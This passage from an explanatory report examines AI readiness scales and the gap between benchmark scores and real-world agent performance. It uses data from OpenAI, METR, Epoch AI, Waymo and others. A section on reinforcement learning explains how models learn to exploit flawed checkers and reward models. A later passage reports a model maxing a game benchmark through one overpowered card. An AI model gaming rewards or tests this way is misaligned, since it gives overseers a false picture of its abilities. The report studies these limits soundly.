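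Its levels largely follow the ordinary TRLs, with stricter conditions near the top. A system can reach level 9 only if its operators monitor it for changes in data and performance and have a way to retrain or correct it. Without monitoring, a system stays at level 8 even if people already use it.

Six caps can then lower the level. They cover the definition of the task, the existence of the data, the quality of the data, the legal right to use it, expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the algorithm. Each cap has a value of 9 (no limit), 6 or 4, depending on how serious the problem is. There is also a limit of 7 for systems in regulated fields that have no stated certification. The final level is the smallest of these numbers:

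level = min(level from test evidence, six caps, regulatory limit)

RAIL is a program that applies this rule to a written description of a project. One language model reads the description and assigns a level from the test evidence. Six others each look for problems that would justify one of the caps, without seeing one another's answers, and must quote the passage that justifies any cap they apply. Ordinary code then takes the minimum of the assigned level and the caps. A final language model reviews the result and can lower the level but not raise it.

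Vasquez and colleagues divided the work this way because a single model made two kinds of mistake in early trials. It penalised projects for problems that were not in the description, and it let impressive results outweigh problems that were stated openly.

RAIL was tested on ten master's and doctoral theses in robotics and computer vision from one Mexican institute. All four methods below used Qwen3-32B, a small language model that runs on one graphics card.

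| Method | Average level | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, ordinary TRL | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| One model, Joint Research Centre's TRL for AI | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| One model, unified scale | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
| RAIL's panel, unified scale | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

Six of the ten theses received level 7 under the Joint Research Centre's version, which is implausibly high for student research. In one case, the model's stated justification was that an algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. Its output also described one object as a narrow test, but the rating stayed at level 7.

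The panel's clearest success was its assessment of a thesis on detecting tomatoes. A single model using the unified scale rated the thesis at level 5 and found no problems. The panel's data-quality model found a sentence in the thesis that described the real test images as unbalanced between classes, and capped the rating at level 4.

But most of the difference between 6.2 and 4.5 came from changing the scale rather than using a panel. A single model with the unified scale averaged 4.7, and the panel agreed with it on eight of the ten theses. The panel took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for one model. A more capable language model might follow all the rules without a panel.

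None of these results shows that RAIL is accurate, because no experts had rated the theses. Vasquez and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a larger test with expert ratings.

### An invented example of a cap

Suppose a company sells a phone app that identifies crop diseases from photographs. About 40,000 farmers have used it for two growing seasons, and the company monitors its accuracy and corrects problems. This evidence supports level 9, and the app needs no official certification.

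The company admits in its report that it took many training photographs from an online forum and doesn't know whether it had the right to use them. That sets the data-legality cap at 4. The company also admits that nobody has checked the labels on photographs of rare diseases, and we can suppose this sets the data-quality cap at 6. The other caps stay at 9.

level = min(9, 9, 9, 6, 4, 9, 9, 9) = 4

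If the forum's members give permission, the level rises from 4 to 6. If the company then checks the labels and finds them correct, the level rises to 9, even though the app has not changed.

The number 4 alone would mislead a reader, because level 4 usually describes components that work together in a controlled setting, while this app has thousands of users. RAIL's output lists the level from test evidence separately from the caps, which avoids this confusion.

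The example also shows a weakness in RAIL, which caps a score only when the description mentions a problem. A report that left out the forum would have scored 6 instead of 4. Vasquez and colleagues chose this rule to keep the program from inventing problems. The rule is sensible for sorting research papers, but an investor or a regulator would need to ask about the missing information.

### Grading an organisation

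Some scales with similar names grade the organisation that uses AI. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) divides an organisation's use of AI into 20 dimensions, such as strategy, staff training, data security and monitoring. Staff answer one multiple-choice question per dimension, and each answer corresponds to one of five levels. At level 1, projects are isolated and nobody senior leads them. By level 3, the organisation has documented methods that apply to all its projects. Each organisation chooses its own target level, since the highest may not be worth the cost.

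An organisation's readiness score doesn't show whether a particular product is ready, since an experienced hospital can buy an untested diagnostic tool and a small firm with no AI strategy can install a reliable one. The score is still useful because a mature organisation is more likely to notice when a tool stops working. It overlaps with the governance and human readiness parts of the AI Readiness Level, which cover the people and procedures around one system.

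### How far to trust the scales

Raters' judgements vary, and nobody has measured by how much on most of these scales. Vasquez and colleagues cite one small comparison that used the ordinary TRL. In it, a language-model assistant gave the same level as experts for four of eight prototypes and was one level away for three more. An error of one level matters if a project needs level 6 to get funding. The comparison doesn't show how often experts agree with each other.

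Browne and Bailey admit that alignment is partly a value judgement and that human readiness can be subjective. They suggest using independent assessors and replacing opinions with measurements where possible, such as how operators perform in exercises. RAIL's quotations let a second reader check the passage behind each cap. These methods help reveal disagreements between raters but don't guarantee agreement.

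The number of scales is also growing. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) proposes nine levels for prompts, the written instructions people give a language model. MITRE plans to add a software scale to the five in its toolkit. Other researchers have made versions for clinical AI and for businesses. Decision makers already struggle to interpret TRLs as indicators of trust, according to ITEC's *Mind the Gap* (2026), a conference session on readiness levels for AI.

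Guinard replies that his scale connects existing methods and doesn't compete with them. Lavin and colleagues wanted MLTRL to become a common language, and Vasquez and colleagues tried to unify the earlier scales. So far, each attempt at a common scale has added another scale. A rating is only meaningful if it comes with the name of the scale and the evidence behind it.

There is even less evidence that the scales predict success. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues applied theirs to 25 ideas for AI products, but none had reached the market and the study had no comparison group. They cite an earlier study in which start-ups that used the original version of their method succeeded significantly more often than others. That version had no measures specific to AI, and well-run companies may have been more likely to use it. A proper test would rate many projects early and compare the ratings with the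 projects' outcomes years later.

The designers make more modest claims than this criticism assumes. Lavin and colleagues call MLTRL "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot", and Browne and Bailey say their framework reveals risks but can't remove them all. A checklist can be useful without predicting anything if it helps people find problems they would otherwise miss. But funders who use the levels to choose between projects are treating them as predictions, which requires better evidence.

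General-purpose models are the hardest to assess because companies update them often and people use them for almost anything, so there is no fixed product or task to certify. Browne and Bailey restrict their framework to narrow systems. Guinard ties each rating to a named version of a model and leaves open how to handle models that change. Under MLTRL, a product that changes every month would go back to level 7 or earlier each time.

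Lavin and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of test cases and running every new version through it. Browne and Bailey similarly want automatic tests to run after each update. This works when the job is defined. For example, a hospital that uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes could collect difficult notes, test each version on them and keep the old version until the new one passes. The model's readiness rating would apply only to that version and that job, so if the supplier replaced the model without warning, the hospital would have to test it again before relying on the rating.

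## The gap between test results and working use

An AI agent can score well on a benchmark and still fail at half the jobs people give it. Most benchmark results support only TRL 4 to 6, while dependable work for real users corresponds to TRL 7 to 9. The most detailed data on this gap concern coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code over many steps.

### OpenAI's figures on its own researchers

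OpenAI published two reports in 2026, both titled *Research acceleration*, on how agents perform in its research department. The first, from September, explains the method, and the second updates the figures to October.

The tasks are whatever researchers happened to ask for, and "researcher" covers everyone in the department, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Both the success rates and the task lengths are therefore estimates, and the agent might mistake a convincing but wrong result for a success. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and in the September charts it also dropped any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

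OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarised:

| Estimated human time | Success without human intervention, March 2026 | Success without human intervention, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

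An agent that fails by this measure may still produce something useful after a correction. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. Researchers complained in interviews about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop" (careless machine-made output), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months.

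The TRL depends on whether the system being assessed includes a human supervisor. Researchers have used agents daily for months while checking and correcting them, which supports TRL 8 or 9 for routine coding under supervision. An agent that must finish a four-hour task alone fails more often than it succeeds. Such attempts demonstrate the agent in the real setting, which justifies TRL 7 at most. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition includes human direction, so the claim is compatible with a low success rate for unaided work.

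### Changes in what people delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better models. This effect could be large. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79 percent on monitoring tasks and 25 percent on serving-code tasks, which make up the rest of its work. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 percent of the work, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 percent without any change in the agent.

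People who come to trust an agent may also give it harder work, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. OpenAI saw requests shift towards higher-level and longer tasks between January and August. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this bias, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had a similar problem when it measured how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the true acceleration was probably larger than in the raw data. A cleaner test at OpenAI would give the March and October agents the same set of real tasks.

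### Naam's comparison

METR is best known for its time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared benchmark horizons with the companies' internal data. He concluded that the benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He had already expressed scepticism about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

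A direct comparison was difficult because METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 the best models had nearly exhausted even an expanded set. Naam's estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Naam converted each model's ECI score into the METR horizon it would imply at 80 percent success, then divided that horizon by the one observed inside a company to get the ratio. Naam took the internal data from OpenAI's November report and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model.

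| Source of the longer horizon, at 80% success | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| ECI estimate for the leading models on 1 September 2026: 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress | 111 | 114 |

Working backwards from 26.7 hours gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the first row is based on the same internal figures, the matching models had benchmark horizons between six and seven hours.

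The twelve-minute figure is consistent with a 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates, with task length on a logarithmic scale. Fitting the same kind of curve to OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50 percent horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. The March figures give 51 minutes and 13 minutes. By this rough calculation, the task length at which agents succeed half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time changed little.

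That fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But some of the slowness may come from the curve used to estimate the horizon. A METR researcher who helped design the measure warns that the curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit its two ends separately, so better results on long tasks can lower the estimated 80 percent horizon.

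### Objections to the ratios

Critics questioned whether ECI is a good way to link the two kinds of data. A model's general score doesn't necessarily determine how it does on long software tasks, and 26.7 hours is much longer than most of the tasks that METR had timed. Even directly measured horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applying that factor to the ratio of 33 gives a range from 14 to 76.

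Equal ratios also don't represent equal improvements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Both companies' internal horizons fall in that range. If the same pattern holds for their work, going from 12 to 30 minutes might take little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 6.6 hours would still be a 13-fold increase. Naam's comparison with *AI 2027* avoids the ECI conversion because the scenario forecasts task lengths, but it tests a forecast and provides little evidence about benchmarks.

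Some of the researchers' requests may have been impossible, which would affect the 80 percent horizon more than the 50 percent horizon. If 15 percent of the requests were impossible as written, an agent would need to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Removing that share from OpenAI's October figures and redrawing the curve raises the 80 percent horizon from 16 to 33 minutes. That would halve the ratio, so impossible requests at this rate would explain only part of the gap.

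The remaining objection is that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, because they compare the leading models anywhere with work inside two particular companies. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with a benchmark estimate for a matching model.

Anthropic's own position is hard to check. According to The Rundown AI, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (likely range 1.5 to 2.8). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants the company to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.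 The 1.9 figure also comes from benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often Claude finishes ordinary research work unaided.

The horizon also depends on who is timed. METR timed skilled professionals, and its researcher notes that engineers at the leading AI companies would be faster. A task that counts as four hours on METR's scale might count as two at OpenAI, so the same work would give a shorter horizon if measured by OpenAI engineers' times.

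Naam has good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what researchers can delegate. The objections make the exact multiples unreliable, but they don't remove a gap of this size. METR's researcher agrees with part of Naam's conclusion, writing that a 50 percent horizon of a given length doesn't mean that people can delegate every shorter task.

### Why real work is harder

Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can grade, and Naam argues that this favours clear-cut problems over messy ones. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and well defined. Developers can also train models on such tasks by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. A model may therefore have been trained far more on work that resembles the test than on the work its users need.

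Real requests leave many requirements unstated. A software project's maintainers may want a change to follow the project's style, reuse existing code and be easy to modify later, while automatic tests check only whether the program gives the right results. To study this difference, METR (2025) scored agents on 18 real software issues both with the original developers' tests and by manual review. In 2026 METR reported that maintainers would not accept many of the changes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

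Fifteen of those 18 issues came from a project with about eight million lines of code. The maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each of the 18, but they already knew the code. A newcomer, human or AI, must first find the relevant files and learn why earlier developers wrote them as they did. A self-contained benchmark task requires little of that work.

Some requests also require deciding what is worth doing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

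### How reliable an agent must be

The success rate an agent needs depends on how much harm its mistakes do and on whether someone catches them. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. She gives it to an agent, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the work herself if the agent fails. With a 46 percent success rate, she spends an average of 2.1 hours per task and saves almost an hour. If her checks catch every error, delegating the task saves time whenever the agent succeeds more than 17 percent of the time.

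If she doesn't check, and each unnoticed error later takes 100 hours to repair, delegation saves time only when the agent's success rate is above 97 percent. The same agent can therefore be useful to a researcher who reviews its work and unfit for a job where nobody does. METR's researcher similarly says that some tasks, where reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect, need a success rate of at least 98 percent to be worth automating.

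Review may also take more effort as agents take on longer tasks. A METR researcher expects that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. If so, doubling the time horizon would not double the amount of work people can automate.

Few benchmarks can show whether an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called 50 percent "a low bar" and pointed to the lack of data at 95 or 99 percent. METR's researcher estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1 percent of those tasks could be allowed to contain errors, because if 2 percent were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent and its estimated 99 percent horizon would be zero.

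A company that wants an agent to work unsupervised therefore has to collect much of this evidence from its own operations. It can start by having people check the agent's work and record every correction, then drop the checks only for jobs where errors have become rare enough. Based on OpenAI's figures, the checks could probably be dropped for monitoring training runs before they could be dropped for writing serving code, but a 79 percent success rate is still too low if a missed problem could ruin an expensive run.

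### Use, adoption and profit

Heavy use of agents doesn't guarantee a matching rise in output. OpenAI valued the median researcher's daily use of agents at $2,400 in October, 62 percent more than in September. Yet Grendel1209 (2026) observed in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, based on the charts in the November report. Experiments are only a rough measure of research, and OpenAI says a shortage of computing power can also limit progress.

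Other organisations may not adopt a tool that works well for its developer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Almost everyone at OpenAI used it, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. Johnston and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, measured how many people used Codex and what they asked it to do. A business could use Codex heavily by these measures and still spend more on agents than it earns from their work.

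## Why the parts of AI mature at different speeds

OpenAI's agents succeed three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing code to serve models, and whole fields of AI differ by more than that. Five causes probably explain much of the difference: whether a computer can check success, how much training data exists, how quickly and cheaply developers can run trials, how much harm an error does, and whether a regulator must approve the result. The first three mainly affect how fast a system improves, while the last two mainly affect how good it must be before people can use it.

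### Why training needs a reliable reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the program can compare the model's answer with a known one, and in software, it can run tests. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can repeat the process millions of times.

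The reward must be reliable because the model learns to produce whatever is rewarded. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a set of problems, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones are rewarded, so 31 percent of the rewarded answers are wrong. On harder problems, where the model solves only 1 percent, 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones are rewarded, and the wrong share rises to 83 percent. A checker that works well enough for easy problems can therefore ruin training on hard ones. If the checker's mistakes follow a pattern, the model also gets better at producing the wrong answers the checker accepts.

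Nobody can write a program that reliably checks a philosophical essay or a research plan. Developers can pay people to score a model's attempts, or train a second model to imitate those people's scores. But people are slow and often disagree, and the first model can learn to exploit the second's mistakes.

Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in mathematics and programming, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. AI companies had also targeted those two fields, so some of the acceleration there may come from the extra investment.

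The same contrast can appear within a single model. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. That was only one task, but METR has since tested judgement more directly.

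### METR's tests of judgement

Kinniment and colleagues included two tests of judgement in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America summarised both from a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

In one test, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These findings are consistent if a borderline design still isn't worth using.

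In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), since it had used that dataset in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, AI safety and voting systems. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including whether it attacks a central point, how strong the attack is and whether its claims are correct. A model rates the same critiques, and one way to score it is to count how often it ranks two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the experts rated very differently.

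One of the texts is an attempt to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts rated the objection's strength between 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated it 0.9. A better objection is that the second premise contains the hidden moral claim, since it implies that Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are true. The experts gave this objection the highest possible rating for strength.

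More capable models generally did better on these arguments in 2025. Reasoning at length before answering did not usually help, even though reasoning models had made rapid progress in mathematics and code. Cooper and colleagues noticed that models often reached a wrong conclusion after little thinking, and that worked examples prevented some of these mistakes.

Collecting expert ratings is slow. A short text and critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so even at five minutes each, the 1,458 ratings in the collection represent about 120 hours of skilled work. The ratings are also partly subjective, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques. A model could also score well by recognising the researchers' writing style instead of judging the argument, because the long critiques the researchers wrote are almost always strong.

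In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to reduce the disagreement between raters. They asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their differences and revise their scores, then kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident. They estimated that human researchers would agree with the resulting labels 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model was probably worse than the researchers and may have been little better than guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

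### Unfamiliar games and the supply of data

A model performs best on work that resembles its training examples. The internet has a great deal of text and code but very few records of people learning an obscure game, or of the forces their fingers apply when they fold a shirt. Where examples are scarce, developers have to produce their own or hope that the model can learn while doing the task.

Epoch AI built a benchmark called EBR-bench to test that kind of learning by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game. Epoch AI chose the game because models were unlikely to have memorised it and because it needs little spatial reasoning. The tested part takes an experienced person two to four hours and has 21 objectives. Models played 10 or 30 times, could keep notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count. Epoch AI's July 2026 report, *AI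 doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, found that their scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player had achieved.

A rule about fatigue caused much of the trouble. A player who gets tired loses cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round and random play lost 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although a good deck can double the achievable score. Even when Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch AI concluded that training data still limited models, since focused training on such games could plausibly have helped.

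By late September that result was out of date. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid most of the planning the benchmark was meant to test.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best models' average score is now above the median person's, and they occasionally match the top human score. The comparison group was only 13 people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, who could each play for up to 60 paid hours.

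Learning has also improved, but less. Epoch AI measures it by comparing a model's score after ten games with its score when it gets two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models were gaining two or three. An outside audit found that the note-taking arrangements held models back, so their ability to learn may be greater than these results show.

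Models may learn faster when they get more feedback. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks in science, software and other fields, agents work for at least 12 hours and receive detailed feedback along the way. Their learning speed roughly doubled every three months across model generations. In the game Earthborne Rangers, by contrast, players have to discover the scored objectives themselves.

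Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels. It did this with OpenAI's own software, which carries the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Willison noted that Astra scored 99.9 percent with this software but 62.7 percent with the default software. A shortage of matching examples is therefore a weaker barrier than it appeared in July.

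### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have had plenty of data, and a computer can detect many of their failures, but they took decades to become a product. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98 percent of a 2,849-mile journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers controlled the accelerator and brakes. In 2004 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than about 7 miles along the 142-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar race in 2005, and six completed a course with traffic in a mock town in 2007.

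Google began its own project in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, with no one else in the car. The project became a company called Waymo, which launched a paid taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, at first with safety drivers. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, 25 years after the journey to San Diego.

Waymo was running commercial driverless taxis in 13 US metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, 50 percent more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In late October, it announced almost 250 square miles of extra coverage in five areas, including Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage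 in 5 cities*). This record supports TRL 9 for driverless taxis within chosen areas, but not for a car that can drive anywhere.

Slow trials explain part of the long wait. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven in 2024. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the test would take nearly two years. Simulated driving is much faster, but it is convincing only for situations engineers can simulate accurately. Testers can also count less serious collisions, which produce useful statistics sooner. Waymo reported 201 collisions in that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, including any contact, however minor.

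One bad error can also end a project. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. A chatbot's wrong answer rarely does that much damage to its maker. Waymo reduces the risk partly by using remote staff, so the service that has reached TRL 9 includes them. They helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, about once every 200 miles.

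Regulation had its clearest effect in August 2026, when the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to serve more of Los Angeles and the Bay Area and to enter San Diego and Sacramento. The area in Waymo's official filings grew from five counties to 18. Hubbard cautions that the larger area shows where Waymo intends to operate, not where people took rides. The approval removed one obstacle, but Waymo still had to do the practical work of expanding, and it said the rollout would be gradual.

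### Robots in a factory and in a simulation

Robots that handle objects lack data, and their trials are slow. Each trial takes time on an expensive machine, and somebody may have to reset the objects afterwards. If a trial takes 30 seconds, one robot can complete at most 2,880 a day. A developer can run a 30-second software test on 1,000 computers at once and get 2.88 million results a day.

Two results from November 2026 seem to show very different levels of skill. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

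The 35-point difference doesn't measure how much better one system is than the other, because nobody has run both on the same tasks. Google DeepMind used models made for robots and reported its own results on one kind of job. Artificial Analysis tested models made mainly for language and code, and averaged their results over ten tasks, which can hide complete failure at some of them. A simulation also leaves out some physical difficulties, such as worn joints and parts that slip, while a factory lets engineers control the lighting and the position of the parts.

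The two results support different readiness levels. The factory trial tested a prototype in its real setting, which is evidence for TRL 7 at a low level of generality. A simulation can support TRL 6 at most, and 61 percent is too low to justify that for the ten tasks as a whole. The factory robot's 96 percent success rate isn't enough to determine whether it is ready for routine use. If it handled 1,000 parts in a shift, it would fail with 40 of them, which might be acceptable if each failure left a part in its bin, but not if each one stopped the production line.

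### The OECD's profile of AI abilities

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has compared AI with people across a wider range of abilities. More than 50 experts worked on its AI Capability Indicators over five years, and the OECD released a trial version on 3 June 2025. The indicators cover nine abilities, each rated on a five-level scale whose top level represents full human ability.

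The 2025 ratings put language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory at level 3, and social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence at level 2. The pattern partly fits the five causes. Text and images are plentiful, while data on physical movement are scarce and success in a social situation is hard to check. Problem solving looks like an exception, because computers can check solutions to many kinds of problem. But the ratings described systems from about the end of 2024, when reasoning models were new, and problem solving has improved rapidly since then.

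The OECD planned to keep the indicators up to date during 2026 and to link them to jobs, according to its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*. It has since published a method for linking them to jobs, and found that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision (OECD, 2026). The 2025 ratings are now better evidence that AI's abilities were uneven than of each ability's current level.

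### Testing the explanation

The five causes often occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. The most informative cases are those where most of the causes are absent.

| Case | Cause that fits best | Why other causes fit less well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging philosophical arguments | No automatic check | Texts are plentiful, a model can try again cheaply, and mistakes in a test harm nobody |
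| Earthborne Rangers, July 2026 | Little training data | A program counts the objectives, and losing a game does no harm |
| Driverless taxis before 2020 | Costly errors and slow trials | Road data were plentiful, and computers could detect many failures |
| Waymo's wider permission in California, August 2026 | Regulatory approval | Waymo was already running driverless taxis in the state |
| Robots that handle objects | Little data and slow trials | A camera can often confirm success, and many mistakes are harmless |

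A weakness of this explanation is that it is easy to pick a suitable cause after seeing the result. If ease of checking were the only cause, models would have succeeded early at Earthborne Rangers, which is scored automatically. They would also have made little progress at designing evaluations, but they improved at it within a year.

General-purpose models account for some of these surprises, because training on one kind of work can improve performance on another. A language model controlling a humanoid is the clearest example, since robots had previously depended mostly on specialised software. Another example is the computer card game Slay the Spire, which leading models could barely win a few months before October 2026. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen then found that leading models won more than 90 percent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 percent at the hardest. Developers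 might have trained the models on similar games, so this doesn't prove that the skill came from training on other kinds of work.

Such transfer can make up for missing data, and perhaps in part for missing checks. It does much less to reduce the damage from errors or the need for approval. A better general model might drive more safely, but its maker would still have to log enough miles to show this and persuade a regulator to accept the evidence.

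## How one missing component can hold back a whole system

The parts of an AI system mature at different speeds, so the whole system can stay unusable for years while most of its parts improve. It can then become usable within months, once the last essential part is ready. Someone who sees only the finished product may think the technology advanced suddenly, even if every part improved steadily.

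### The weakest-component rule

Under the weakest-component rule, a system is only as ready as its least ready essential component:

system level = min(TRL of component 1, TRL of component 2, ..., TRL of component n)

In NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, a single element at TRL 2 puts the whole system at TRL 2. RAIL similarly takes the minimum of a test-based level and several caps.

The formula should include only components that the system needs to do its job. *Mathematical Properties of Interfaces*, a George Washington University thesis, objects that using the lowest component rating lets one very immature component lower the whole system's rating even if that component isn't critical. Leaving out optional components avoids this, but the result then depends on reviewers' judgement of what is optional.

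Mature components don't guarantee a mature system either. If nobody has ever joined the components into one unit, NASA gives the unit a lower level than its parts. How much lower depends on how complicated the joining is, which senior engineers have to judge.

### Integration readiness levels

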